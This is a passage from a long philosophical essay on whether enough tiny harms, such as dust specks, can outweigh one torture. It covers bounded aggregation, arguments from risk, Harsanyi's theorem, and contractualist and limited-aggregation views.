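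In a comment beneath the essay, a defender of the view replied that suffering just below the threshold may feel very different from suffering above it, and that one can keep making extreme suffering less bad without it ever ceasing to be extreme. Voorhoeve and Binmore compared this second possibility to Achilles and the tortoise. It does not arise if each step reduces the suffering by the same amount, because enough steps will then bring it below the threshold.

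The essay also considers setting the threshold by the total amount of suffering, so that enough milder suffering could count as extreme. That would stop the mugger. But if the total were just below the threshold, one more person stepping on a Lego brick could matter more than the greatest happiness of any number of people. Whether the Lego brick mattered that much would depend on how much others had already suffered, perhaps even on whether somebody broke a leg ten thousand years ago.

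### Bounded aggregation

Another way to keep the specks from outweighing the torture is to let each one count for less than the last. Suppose that n specks together have a badness of

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

and that the torture has a badness of 2. One speck then has a badness of 0.5, two have 0.75, and ten have about 0.999. Every extra speck makes things worse, but the total never reaches 1, so no number of specks is as bad as the torture. Unlike the pairs, this uses only ordinary numbers.

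Dagher (2025) defends a view of this type in *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion*. As an illustration, he suggests that no number of pinpricks could make the world worse by more than 1 million units, whereas a billion horrific tortures make it worse by 1 billion. If he were about to look at a distant planet through a telescope, he would hope to see any number of pinpricks rather than those tortures.

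He openly admits that his view has a strange implication. Some world containing, say, ten billion people in pain must be worse than a world where 50 trillion times as many people have a pain 99.999999999 per cent as intense. "That's pretty nuts!!" he writes. Strictly, his view implies that some such pair of worlds exists for any drop in intensity, however small, and the pair can depend on the size of the drop.

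A simpler example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, adapted here from goods to harms, shows how a bound can spread the break over several steps. Suppose one torture has a badness of 5, one broken leg 3 and one sprain 2, and each further harm of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. The total badness then stays below 10 for tortures, 6 for broken legs and 4 for sprains. Three broken legs, at 5.25, are worse than one torture, and three sprains, at 3.5, are worse than one broken leg. But no number of sprains is worse than one torture. Weak breaks remain, as the proof requires. For example, two tortures, at 7.5, are worse than any number of broken legs.

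Dagher gives two reasons for thinking that such breaks are tolerable. First, as pains get milder, larger numbers of people have to make up for more and more lost intensity, and he thinks there is a limit to how much they can make up for. Second, people are bad at imagining large numbers, so making the pains of hundreds of trillions of people slightly worse is a much bigger change than it sounds.

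The second reason seems to undermine the view it is meant to support. If a slight increase in pain matters so much because hundreds of trillions of people suffer it, then adding many times that number of people, each suffering the whole pain, should matter even more. Dagher needs the number of people to count fully when their pain gets worse but very little when more people suffer the pain.

The bound causes worse problems if it applies to torture as well. Suppose that n tortures have a total badness of

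4 × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ)

so that the first has a badness of 2, as before. The second adds 1, the third adds 0.5 and the fourth adds 0.25. The first speck, remember, adds 0.5. So if three people are being tortured and nobody has yet had a speck in the eye, it would be better for a fourth person to be tortured than for one person to get a speck. A slower decline would only postpone this. Whatever the formula, if the total can never pass a fixed limit, the amount added by one more torture must eventually shrink towards zero.

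The example also shows that, without separability, people unaffected by our choice can reverse a comparison. One torture is worse than one speck if nobody else is suffering, but better if three other people will be tortured whatever we do, even if those three live in another galaxy. Parfit thought it absurd that research into ancient Egypt could be relevant to whether we should have children. On this view, such research could also be relevant to how bad a torture is.

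Dagher could limit the total badness of mild pains but not that of torture. Vinding describes a similar view, on which the badness of mildly bad lives levels off but that of extremely bad lives doesn't. Each further torture would then be as bad as the first. But Dagher would have to say where in the spectrum of pains the limits begin, and how bad a mild pain is would still depend on what strangers suffer. By the first formula, thirty specks on a distant planet would make the next speck here about a billion times less bad than it would otherwise be, even though it would irritate the eye just as much.

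Bentham's Bulldog adds that bounded aggregation doesn't capture the intuition that makes it attractive. People who think that no number of specks could outweigh the torture probably also think that no number of harms as bad as the *first* speck could. But if the first speck has a badness of 0.5 and the torture has a badness of 2, five harms as bad as the first speck add up to 2.5 and outweigh the torture.

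Dagher replies that the scale of value may be nonlinear, so that later specks can be just as bad as the first even though the total levels off. To see how this could work, suppose we relabel each badness b given by the formula as −log₂(1 − b). One speck goes from 0.5 to 1, two specks go from 0.75 to 2, and n specks go to n, so every speck counts equally. But the torture, which was at 2 on the old scale, has no place on the new one. Every number from 0 upwards now stands for some amount of specks, and the torture lies beyond all of them. Dagher acknowledges that his view then looks much more like the view that torture is infinitely bad.

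The reply therefore keeps the specks equally bad by turning the bound into something like lexical priority. Whether the result is utilitarian depends on which version he chooses. If later specks are less bad than earlier ones, the value of an outcome isn't the sum of what happens to each person, and the theory fails the usual test of summation. Bergman's own list of the parts of utilitarianism includes the looser "aggregating or summing", which a bounded theory would satisfy. If every speck counts equally and the torture takes priority, the theory can be utilitarian, but it needs the strong break that bounded aggregation was supposed to avoid.

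### The price in happiness

A utilitarian who gives torture lexical priority over specks must also decide how both compare with happiness. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) shows that these decisions are connected. Its argument is about whole lives and has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives just bad enough not to be worth living. The second is that enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. The argument also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability.

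By Nebel's reasoning, the first premise implies that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second premise, adding a vast population of blissful people to the world makes it worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding the blissful people along with one tortured life also makes the world worse. This is true however many blissful people there are, so no amount of happiness can make up for one tortured life.

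The same argument works with specks in place of slightly bad lives. If the torture is worse than any number of specks, and enough specks could outweigh any amount of happiness, then no amount of happiness could make up for the torture. This is Bergman's claim, which is bolder than ranking the torture as worse than any number of specks.

Some people will welcome this. In a story by Ursula Le Guin, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on keeping one child locked up in misery, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen doubts that their sympathy shows happiness can't make up for such suffering. Readers may be reacting to the wrong done to the child, or to the citizens' complicity in it. Mogensen imagines instead that the child lives in a far-off country, and that the people of Omelas would have to sacrifice their happiness to rescue her. It then no longer seems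 clear that they must rescue her.

The bigger worry is extinction. Some future lives will almost certainly be terrible, so if nothing can make up for even one of them, it would apparently be better if no one were ever born again. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* makes this objection. Bergman replies that nobody can end all sentient life, and that uncertainty about morality and respect for other people's values are strong reasons not to try. These are good reasons not to pursue extinction, but they don't show that it wouldn't be better. Mogensen notes that one could set the threshold at suffering so dreadful that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Fifty years of torture might then fall below the threshold, and the specks could outweigh it.

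Rejecting completeness doesn't help much, since a very similar argument shows that extinction wouldn't be worse than a future containing enough tortured lives, however happy everyone else was. The remaining option is to deny that enough slight harms can outweigh any amount of happiness. Mogensen describes a theory that does this, lexical total utilitarianism, which assigns each life a pair of numbers. The first measures how the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy and meaning, and takes priority over the second, which measures the trivial ones. No number of slightly bad lives can then outweigh an excellent one. For example, there may be some 10,000 trillion ants alive, and if their lives are only just not worth living, they could never outweigh the best human lives.

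That seems to be the most comfortable position for a utilitarian who rejects the outweighing claim. It lets her say that a great friendship is worth any number of specks, and people who reject the claim tend to believe things like that anyway. But if the first number includes great happiness as well as agony, enough bliss for other people could make up for fifty years of torture. She also still has to accept that, for some pair of nearly identical pains, one person suffering the first is worse than a googolplex people suffering the second.

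## Arguments from small risks of great harm

Some arguments for the outweighing claim rely on risk rather than on a chain of pains. They start from the facts that people accept small risks of terrible harm for trivial benefits and that a small risk, taken often enough, almost always leads to that harm.

### Deaths for the sake of convenience

The speed-limit example that Huemer borrowed from Norcross is an argument of this kind. In Norcross's version, a national limit of 50 miles an hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet most people don't think the United States is morally obliged to impose one. Some people who heard the argument concluded that it does have this obligation, and Norcross answered that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40, or 30, or a ban on private cars. So nearly everyone accepts that enough convenience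 can justify some deaths. Anyone who thinks no number of headaches could justify a death must find an important difference between the two cases.

Norcross considers eight differences. One is that nobody can tell which victims a lower speed limit would have saved. He replies with the example of a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether the governor has them rounded up and listed first or drops a hydrogen bomb that destroys all trace of who they were. Another difference is that a higher speed limit is not absolutely certain to kill anyone. Norcross replies that few people would feel better about killing someone to cure headaches if the victim played Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber revolver that had one empty chamber.

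A third difference is that legislators who leave the speed limit alone let people die, whereas the headache case involves killing. Norcross responds with a case that involves no killing. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of hour-long headaches in the next town. While running for the last train that will get him there in time, he passes a drowning baby. Leaving the baby to drown seems about as bad as killing somebody to cure the headaches, so people can't be objecting only to the killing.

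Drivers share the benefits of a higher speed limit, and this is the difference that bears most directly on the specks. The higher limit may be a good bet for each driver, saving many hours in return for a slightly higher risk of death. The torture victim gains nothing when other people are spared dust specks. Norcross points out that some of the people killed by a higher limit never benefit from it either, such as pedestrians and those killed by pollution from the extra fuel. He adds that nobody would feel better about killing a headache sufferer if her own headache were cured first.

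Neither answer fully addresses the argument. The fact that a few victims don't drive doesn't show that the policy is a bad bet for the others, and a cure followed by certain death is a bad bet for anyone. In a fairer comparison, the headache sufferers could trade their headaches for a small risk of death.

### Five million headaches

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes that comparison. His target is the principle that one premature death is worse than any number of people having moderate headaches for twenty-four hours. He thinks most people, whether consequentialists or not, accept two judgments that contradict it:

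1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours.

By Transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

The first judgment is plausible because we should expect five of the five million people to die, and the chance that nobody will is less than 1 per cent. The second is plausible because people take such risks for less. Karnofsky puts the risk of dying in a car accident at more than one in 100 million for a few miles of driving. At that rate, driving a few hundred miles carries a risk of at least one in a million, and plenty of people would drive that far to avoid a day with a headache.

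Someone who cares about what each person stands to gain can accept the second judgment and resist the first. The risk is a good bet for each of the five million, but if we already know who the victim would be, he faces certain death. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022) cites psychological research suggesting that people find it particularly troubling to single out one victim and concentrate the whole risk on him.

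This may well explain why a government can raise the speed limit but can't kill a named person to cure headaches. A contractualist, who asks whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, has a reason to treat the two differently. But Norcross's first judgment is about which outcome is better, and it is hard to believe that one death is worse than about five deaths because somebody knew the victim's name beforehand. If singling him out is an additional wrong, we can avoid it by choosing the victim by lot. Gains in prospect therefore support a difference in what people may do, but not the principle that one death is a worse outcome than any number of headaches.

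### Huemer's three options

Norcross relies on particular judgments about risk, which a determined opponent could deny. Huemer instead asks the opponent for a policy on risk. If torture has lexical priority over specks, we know what to do when the results are certain. But suppose an act would certainly spare a vast number of people a speck and has a probability p of causing someone's torture. Huemer thinks a defender of lexical priority can adopt only three policies for such acts.

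The view can tell us to avoid an act whenever the probability of the great harm is greater than zero. Almost any act has some tiny chance of leading to almost any result, so this policy is absurdly demanding. Huemer's example is the principle that we must never knowingly punish the innocent, whatever the benefits. No court is completely certain of a defendant's guilt, so under this policy no court could convict anybody.

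On this view, we should avoid the act only if it is certain to cause a torture. At any lower probability, we should go ahead if enough people would be spared a speck. But no act is ever quite certain to cause a torture, so the priority of torture would never affect a decision.

Alternatively, it can set a threshold. Suppose we may risk a torture to prevent enough specks only if the probability of torture is below one in a million. Act A spares a huge number of people a speck and carries a 0.9 in a million risk of torture. Act B does the same for different people on another continent, with the same risk. Each act is permissible whether or not we perform the other. Together they carry a risk of about 1.8 in a million, so performing both is forbidden.

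Huemer thinks this violates the principle that two rights don't make a wrong: if it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" is essential. A bomb disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample, because she should cut the red wire only if she leaves the blue one alone. A and B don't interact as the wires do.

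A defender of the threshold could say that the acts interact morally, because one uses up some of the permitted risk. Huemer replies that whole systems of acts would then be forbidden, however careful each act was. If courts convict a million people and each conviction has a one-in-100,000 chance of being mistaken, about ten innocent people will go to prison. If one jury's past verdicts used up its share of the risk, it would also need stronger evidence than another jury to convict on the same charge.

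Another suggestion is to apply the threshold to each person separately, so that no individual faces too great a risk. A 10 per cent threshold would then forbid an act with a 10.1 per cent chance of causing one person's torture, but allow picking one of ten groups of a million people at random and torturing everyone in it, because each of the ten million people faces a risk of only 10 per cent.

Huemer's own solution gives torture a finite weight, W, and a chance p of torture the weight p × W. If a torture counts for as much as a billion specks, a one-in-a-million chance of it counts for as much as a thousand specks. He adds that rights and justice can still have great weight and give way only in extreme circumstances. But this approach implies that enough specks outweigh the torture. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why this conclusion is hard to avoid: if some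 amount of good outweighs a small risk, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk.

### Ignoring some risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that lexical views can still give satisfactory guidance with help from decision theory. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops the idea further, without claiming that anything has lexical priority.

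Smith first warns against treating a death as infinitely bad, since any chance of a death would then be infinitely bad too. A doctor choosing between a drug with a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 per cent chance would have no reason to prefer the second. The ordered pairs that give torture priority over specks also solve this problem, with deaths in first place and headaches in second. The expected values of the two drugs are (−0.2, 0) and (−0.01, 0), so the second drug is better.

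But pairs don't help with small risks. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers has a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. That chance makes the first number in the pair nonzero, so it outranks the headaches of any number of friends.

Lee-Stronach responds by leaving an outcome out of the calculation if it is improbable enough. Smith makes this part of the rule for choosing, which is to discard every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, adjust the probabilities of the rest, and then compare the pairs. With a threshold of one in 5 million, you may drive to the pharmacy, but you still mustn't let someone die to prevent headaches.

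Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is a problem because we partly decide what counts as one outcome. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills that all look alike. Ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If "the friend gets a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million and we can't ignore it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and we can ignore all ten. And if we treat every pill separately, every possible outcome falls below the threshold, which leaves no outcomes to include in the calculation.

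Smith therefore proposes that we ignore outcomes that are abnormal, rather than those that are improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car kills someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. If somebody picks a pill at random and it is poisoned, no special explanation is needed. On this view, you may drive to the pharmacy, but you mustn't hand your friend a pill from the pile, even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

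This fits how many people feel about the two cases, and it avoids Huemer's paradox, because on Smith's rules an either-or outcome is exactly as abnormal as its least abnormal possibility. So if we can ignore the risk of each of two acts, we can also ignore the risk of doing both. But the same rule causes difficulty with large numbers. About ten people will die in 100 million trips to the pharmacy. If a death on each trip is abnormal enough to ignore, then so is a death on at least one of the 100 million, although the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. A government could then set a speed limit without considering deaths that it knows will happen. If instead deaths somewhere on the roads are perfectly normal, then by the same rule there is at least one trip on which a death is perfectly normal, and it is wrong to make that trip.

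### Toe stubs across the galaxies

Smith's proposal offers least help with lotteries, and Bentham's Bulldog puts the argument from risk in terms of lotteries. He compares two options:

1. Everyone on Earth is spared a painful stubbed toe.
2. One person gets a one-in-Rayo's-number chance of being spared torture.

Rayo's number is finite but vastly larger than 3^^^3. If you took the second option every millisecond for the whole history of a billion billion billion billion universes, you would still almost certainly never prevent a torture. The first option therefore seems much better, but Smith's account apparently implies that it isn't, because on that account winning a random draw needs no special explanation, however unlikely the win.

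Suppose the same choice arises in each of Rayo's number of galaxies, none of which can affect the others. Bentham's Bulldog also assumes a form of separability for lotteries, on which what happens in distant galaxies makes no difference to which option is better here. The first option is then better in every galaxy, so it is better to choose it in all of them. Choosing it everywhere spares an enormous number of people a stubbed toe, while choosing the second everywhere can be expected to spare one person torture. Some number of mild pains is therefore worse than a torture.

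*Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* restates the argument with risks of torture on one side and specks on the other, and says that this many galaxies would more or less guarantee one torture. That is too strong, because with N galaxies and a 1/N chance of torture in each, the chance of at least one torture is about 63 per cent. With ten times as many galaxies it is above 99.99 per cent, and adding more brings it as close to certainty as we like. Someone who accepts both premises would then have to prefer an all but certain torture, and probably several, to the specks. It would be very odd to do so and still insist that one torture is worse than any number of specks.

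Raph, who thought that unbearable pain marks a natural threshold, objected that these arguments are about decisions, not value. Perhaps it is hard to know what to do about tiny chances of disaster, but that doesn't show which outcome is worse. Bentham's Bulldog answered that his version compares the value of situations that contain risks, without mentioning anyone's decision.

That answer works only if one risky situation can itself be better or worse than another. People do talk this way, for example when they say it is bad for a village to sit below a cracked dam, even if the dam never breaks. Raph could reply that only what actually happens is good or bad, and that we need a separate theory of how to act when we don't know what will happen. On that view, the torture could be worse than any number of specks, and nothing would follow about risks. But Huemer's three options would apply to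 the separate theory. If it required us to accept small risks of torture however often they arose, in practice we would act as we would if enough specks did outweigh the torture.

### Not knowing who the victim will be

The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out a related argument in reply to Bentham's Bulldog. In it, everyone chooses between the options from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will be.

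Suppose that N people will each get a speck unless one of them, picked at random, is tortured. Let a speck have a badness of 1 for the person who gets it, and let the torture have a badness of a billion. Each person is then comparing

a certain speck, with a badness of 1

a 1/N chance of torture, with an expected badness of 1,000,000,000/N

A dust speck and a one-in-N risk of torture are equally bad for each person when N is a billion. When N is larger, everyone does better with the risk. If N were the present population of the world, the risk would be about an eighth as bad as a speck for each person, and with 3^^^3 people it would be practically nothing. Since everyone would choose the risk for themselves, it seems better for the group. And if everyone takes it, one person is certain to be tortured.

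MacIver (2015) uses a similar argument to reduce the dust-speck case to one person's decision. He treats one torture as morally equivalent to a separate 1/N chance of torture for each of the N people, because the expected suffering is the same. One person's fate then has no effect on another's, so we need only ask whether a single person should choose the speck or the risk. MacIver thinks the risk is the only reasonable choice, and that people who disagree don't understand how large N is.

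Someone who would accept no risk of torture, however small, rejects the argument's first step. For that person, torture has no finite badness to divide by N, so no number of people makes the risk worth taking. Dagher, who defends bounded aggregation, takes this position, although he admits that the argument from risk is the one that really worries him. He imagines entering a world, without knowing who he will be, in which Rayo's number of people get a speck and one other person is tortured. He would rather get a slightly worse speck for certain than take that risk.

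Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make ordinary life impossible. If eating ice cream raised your chance of torture at all, you shouldn't eat it, and you shouldn't scratch an itch if doing so raised the chance by one in a googolplex. There is also some minute probability that a torture device will pop into existence beside him in the next second. Reducing that probability by 1 per cent would be better than ending all mild pain on Earth and in the nearest googol galaxies. (A googol is 10^100.)

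Dagher replied that such fanciful risks come with equally fanciful chances of great joy, so they presumably cancel out. That may deal with the torture device, but only if the two chances match exactly, because the slightest imbalance would outweigh every mild pain. The reply also doesn't help when great harm is clearly more likely than great joy. As Karnofsky's utilitarian observes, you could be kidnapped off the street and tortured to death, and you probably neglect many precautions that would make this less likely. Most people would think it unreasonable to stay indoors forever to avoid such a small risk.

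One of Bentham's Bulldog's readers suggested that people refuse the extra risk of torture because they picture their risk rising from zero. Their risk is never zero, because a stranger might break in and torture them in the next few minutes, and the extra risk could be a googol times smaller than the risk of that. People more easily accept a speck's worth of discomfort to avoid "a chance of torture" than to reduce a chance they already live with by an amount too small to matter.

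Another way out is to accept the risk for oneself but deny that the choice with the best prospects for each person must be best for the group. Bounded aggregation seems to lead here. In the version that gives the first speck a badness of 0.5 and the torture a badness of 2, a one-in-a-thousand chance of torture has an expected badness of 0.002 for one person considered alone, so it is much better than a speck. But if a thousand people all take that chance in a single draw, one of them is tortured, with a badness of 2, whereas a thousand specks would have a total badness just below 1. On this view, each person has chosen well for themselves, yet the outcome is worse. Dagher avoids this clash by refusing the gamble even for himself, but that leaves him with Bentham's Bulldog's objection about ice cream.

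Somebody could also object that drawing lots for the victim makes the torture less bad than in Yudkowsky's case. The draw may make it less unfair, but the person who loses still suffers for fifty years. If the torture would be worse than any number of specks without a draw, it is hard to see how a draw could change that.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi turned reasoning of this sort into a theorem in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and has three premises. First, we can rank gambles by how good they are for each person, and this ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that a number for each outcome, the person's utility, represents it. Second, the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall meets the same conditions. Third, if two gambles are equally good for everybody, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and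 worse for nobody, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall value of an outcome must then be a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is greater than zero.

A case with two people shows where the addition comes from. Let V(a, b) be the overall value of Ann gaining a units of utility and Bob gaining b, and let V(0, 0) be 0. Now toss a coin. If it lands heads, Ann gains 2a and Bob gains nothing. If it lands tails, Bob gains 2b and Ann gains nothing. Ann's expected gain is a and Bob's is b, so for each of them the toss is exactly as good as getting those gains for certain. By the third premise, it is equally good overall, and by the second, its overall value is the average of the values of its two results:

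V(a, b) = ½V(2a, 0) + ½V(0, 2b)

If Bob's gain is zero, this gives V(a, 0) = ½V(2a, 0), and in the same way V(0, b) = ½V(0, 2b). Putting these together,

V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b)

The value of both gains is the sum of their separate values, although none of the premises mentioned adding people's gains together.

If we also treat everyone impartially and measure their utilities on a common scale, all the weights are equal. As with prioritarianism, each speck then makes the outcome worse by a fixed amount, and the torture makes it worse by a finite amount, so enough specks are worse than the torture.

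Anyone who accepts these premises is very close to utilitarianism. Suppose Ann and Bob could either gain 1 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 2 and the other nothing. The options offer each of them equally good prospects, so the theorem's premises make the options equally good overall. Someone who cares about equality will prefer the sure gains, and so must reject a premise. The first premise also excludes lexical priority, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions include continuity, which lexical views deny.

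So a non-utilitarian would be largely right to suspect that this argument starts from something like utilitarianism. The spectrum argument and Norcross's judgments about headaches require much weaker assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog didn't include Harsanyi's theorem among his five arguments, and he denied assuming that morality always obeys the axioms of expected utility.

Two other economists, Amartya Sen and John Weymark, objected that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even for those who accept its premises. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent how gambles compare, and they need not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose 25 units of happiness for certain are as good for Ann as an even chance of 100 or nothing. We can represent this by using the square root of her happiness as her utility, since √25 is 5, which is halfway between 0 and √100. If the same is true of everyone,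 Harsanyi's formula adds up the square roots of people's happiness, whereas utilitarians wanted to add up the happiness itself.

The objection matters a great deal to anyone who hoped to prove utilitarianism, but it makes little difference to the conclusion about dust specks, because enough specks still outweigh the torture whether we add up happiness or its square roots.

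## Theories on which small harms add up only sometimes

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a sum of people's utilities, but many non-utilitarians think that adding up people's losses is the wrong way to decide whom to help. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated their view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with an accident at a television station. Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. He can't be freed without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

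Scanlon is a contractualist, so he asks whether we can justify an act to each person it affects. A viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, but Jones can complain about an hour of electric shocks, which is far worse. Nobody can complain about a hundred million interruptions, because nobody suffers more than one. As Zhang explains, on this approach only the reasons that individuals have on their own behalf determine what we may do. This implies that we should prevent fifty years of torture rather than any number of dust specks, because nobody who gets a speck has a complaint nearly as strong as the torture victim's.

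That conclusion is about what one ought to do, whereas the outweighing claim is about which outcome is worse. Henning (2023) notes in *Numbers without aggregation* that Scanlon seems to allow that it is better, in some impersonal sense, if more people live. So one could think Jones should be freed however many people are watching, and still think that interrupting enough viewers would be a worse outcome than leaving him to suffer.

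*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* goes further and denies that the moral importance of what happens to different people adds up at all. It borrows an analogy from John Taurek, who thought there was no moral reason to prefer one death to five. Suppose you can run a hundred metres in nineteen seconds, a friend takes twenty, and Usain Bolt takes nine. There seems to be no way to compare the combined sprinting ability of you and your friend with Bolt's. People can be better or worse at sprinting, but their abilities don't have a total. The same seems true of curiosity and surprise, and perhaps of how much people's misfortunes matter.

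The analogy is suggestive, but the paper admits that intuitions conflict here, since a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when a single death does not. The analogy also doesn't rebut the spectrum argument, whose steps don't depend on a total. Resisting that argument on these grounds would require denying that numbers make any difference to how bad things are.

### Saving five people or one

Taurek denied that different people's losses add up to a greater loss. If he could save either one stranger or five others, he would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance. None of the five would lose more by dying than the one would, and he did not think the five together would suffer any further loss. Henning points out that people often misread Taurek as thinking that we have a duty to toss the coin.

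Most people would save the five without tossing a coin, so critics of aggregation need to explain why numbers matter here and not in the transmitter room. They also need a way of comparing people one at a time that doesn't produce a circular ranking. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* shows how easily one can arise. Four patients have lost the use of all their limbs, and only three pills are available. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three patients, and further pills would do them no more good. The fourth patient would regain one arm from his first pill, the other arm from his second and a leg from his third.

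Suppose we plan to give the fourth patient all three pills. If we gave one of them to somebody else instead, he would lose one limb and the other person would gain two, so a one-by-one comparison favours moving it. The same is true of the second pill and the third, so we end up giving one to each of the first three patients. But the fourth patient would gain three limbs if we went back to the original plan, and nobody else would lose more than two, so the one-by-one comparison now favours giving him all the pills. All the options are available at once, and each is worse than another by this test.

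Scanlon tried to make numbers count without combining anyone's claims. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Bob and Carl. Ann's claim and Bob's are equally strong. If we were still free to save Ann, Carl could complain that his presence made no difference to how we chose, as though his life had no value. Scanlon concludes that Carl's claim breaks the tie.

Zhang finds several faults in this argument. A lottery that gave Bob and Carl a two-thirds chance would also let Carl's presence make a difference. The argument gives Carl the same complaint whether he is one of two people or one of a billion, although leaving a billion people to die seems much harder to justify. The argument is also difficult to extend to unequal harms. Most people would let one person die to save enough others from paralysis. If several paralyses can tie with a death, so that one more breaks the tie, it is unclear why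 enough headaches couldn't do the same.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* makes a similar point with a smaller example. Giving one person $1,000 seems better than giving another person $900, but giving two people $900 each seems better than either. The second $900 doesn't break a tie, because $1,000 already seemed better than a single $900.

Frances Kamm, another critic of aggregation, proposed that Ann's claim and Bob's balance each other, leaving only Carl's. Henning thinks Otsuka has refuted this too. If we compare people one by one, Ann ties with Bob and also with Carl. Carl's claim can break the tie only if we weigh it together with Bob's.

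Henning's own proposal is to let the people in danger vote. Each of them has a claim to a say in the decision, and we respect those claims equally by following the majority. If each person votes to be saved, we save the larger group, but only because treating the voters fairly leads to that result. Had they voted differently, we should do something else. Henning's example is organ waiting lists, which in many countries include patients who need several organs, although saving one of them typically means that several others die. He sees nothing wrong with that if the people affected helped to set the rules democratically.

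People get a say because of what they stand to lose, so one could argue that a person threatened only by a speck has too little at stake to vote on whether somebody else is tortured. Some such restriction is needed, because otherwise the 3^^^3 people facing specks would win every vote.

### Counting only harms that are serious enough

Scanlon also suggested that we should count smaller harms against a larger one only if they are "relevant" to it. Philosophers now call such views limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014) developed the most influential version in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. On his rule, a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should then add up the claims that count on each side and satisfy those with the larger total.

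Suppose, for illustration, that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paralysis 30, and a claim to avoid a headache 0.01, and that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. If we can save either one person from death or four from paralysis, the paralysis claims count because 30 is more than a tenth of 100. Together they come to 120, which is more than 100, so we should save the four. If we can save either one person from death or any number from headaches, we should prevent the death, because 0.01 is less than a tenth of 100 and so none of the headache claims counts. For the same reason, the rule tells us to prevent one person's torture rather than any number of dust specks.

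Many headaches can still together outweigh a harm of similar size. If one person has a headache slightly worse than those of a thousand others, we should cure the thousand rather than the one.

One reason for drawing the line this way is based on what people may do for themselves. I may save my own legs instead of a stranger's life, but I may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that we count a claim if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it before the strongest competing claim. Zhang objects to basing relevance on what the person would be permitted to do. Suppose that a great many people have each solemnly promised Ben to save his life, even if they lose their own arms doing so. None of them may now put their arms first. But a bystander choosing between Ben's life and all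 those arms surely shouldn't ignore the arms.

Zhang argues instead that some considerations stop being reasons at all in certain situations. A stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp would inherit the money if his healthy uncle died, but the stamp gives him no reason, not even a weak one, to hide his uncle's asthma medicine. Similarly, a parent whose family needs money may have misjudged how valuable a Rembrandt is if she sells it to a buyer who will destroy it. Someone who folds the painting up to steady a wobbly table doesn't understand what kind of value it has. On Zhang's view, people who let someone die to prevent headaches make the second kind of mistake.

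He then explains why we should save Bob and Carl. If we save Ann, we treat her life as important enough to justify giving up two others. Bob's life is equally important, so we should be just as ready to give up two lives for his, and readier still to give up one. If we save Bob and Carl, we give up only one life, Ann's. By saving her instead, we undervalue Bob's life compared with hers, and he can complain on his own behalf. His complaint grows stronger as his group gets larger. People facing paralysis can make a similar complaint if there are enough of them, but people with headaches can't, because in this situation their headaches give us no reason to do anything.

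This is more convincing than Scanlon's tie-breaker, but it assumes that losing two lives is worse than losing one, which Taurek denied. Zhang accepts that curing enough headaches may produce more well-being than saving a life, so, as he notes, the spectrum argument doesn't threaten his position. He offers no reason to reject the outweighing claim.

### Adding the same people to both sides

Voorhoeve's rule runs into trouble when each group contains people facing different harms. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, set out a problem that the philosopher Patrick Tomlin discovered. With the figures above, we should save four people from paralysis rather than one from death, by 120 to 100. Now add ten people with broken legs to each group:

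| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 death: 100 | 4 paralyses: 120 |
| Added | 10 broken legs: 40 | 10 broken legs: 0 |
| Total | 140 | 120 |

The broken legs in group A count, because they compete with paralysis at most and 4 is more than a tenth of 30. Those in group B don't count, because they compete with a death. We should now save group A, although we have added the same thing to both sides. This conflicts with a principle closely related to separability, that equal additions to both sides cancel out.

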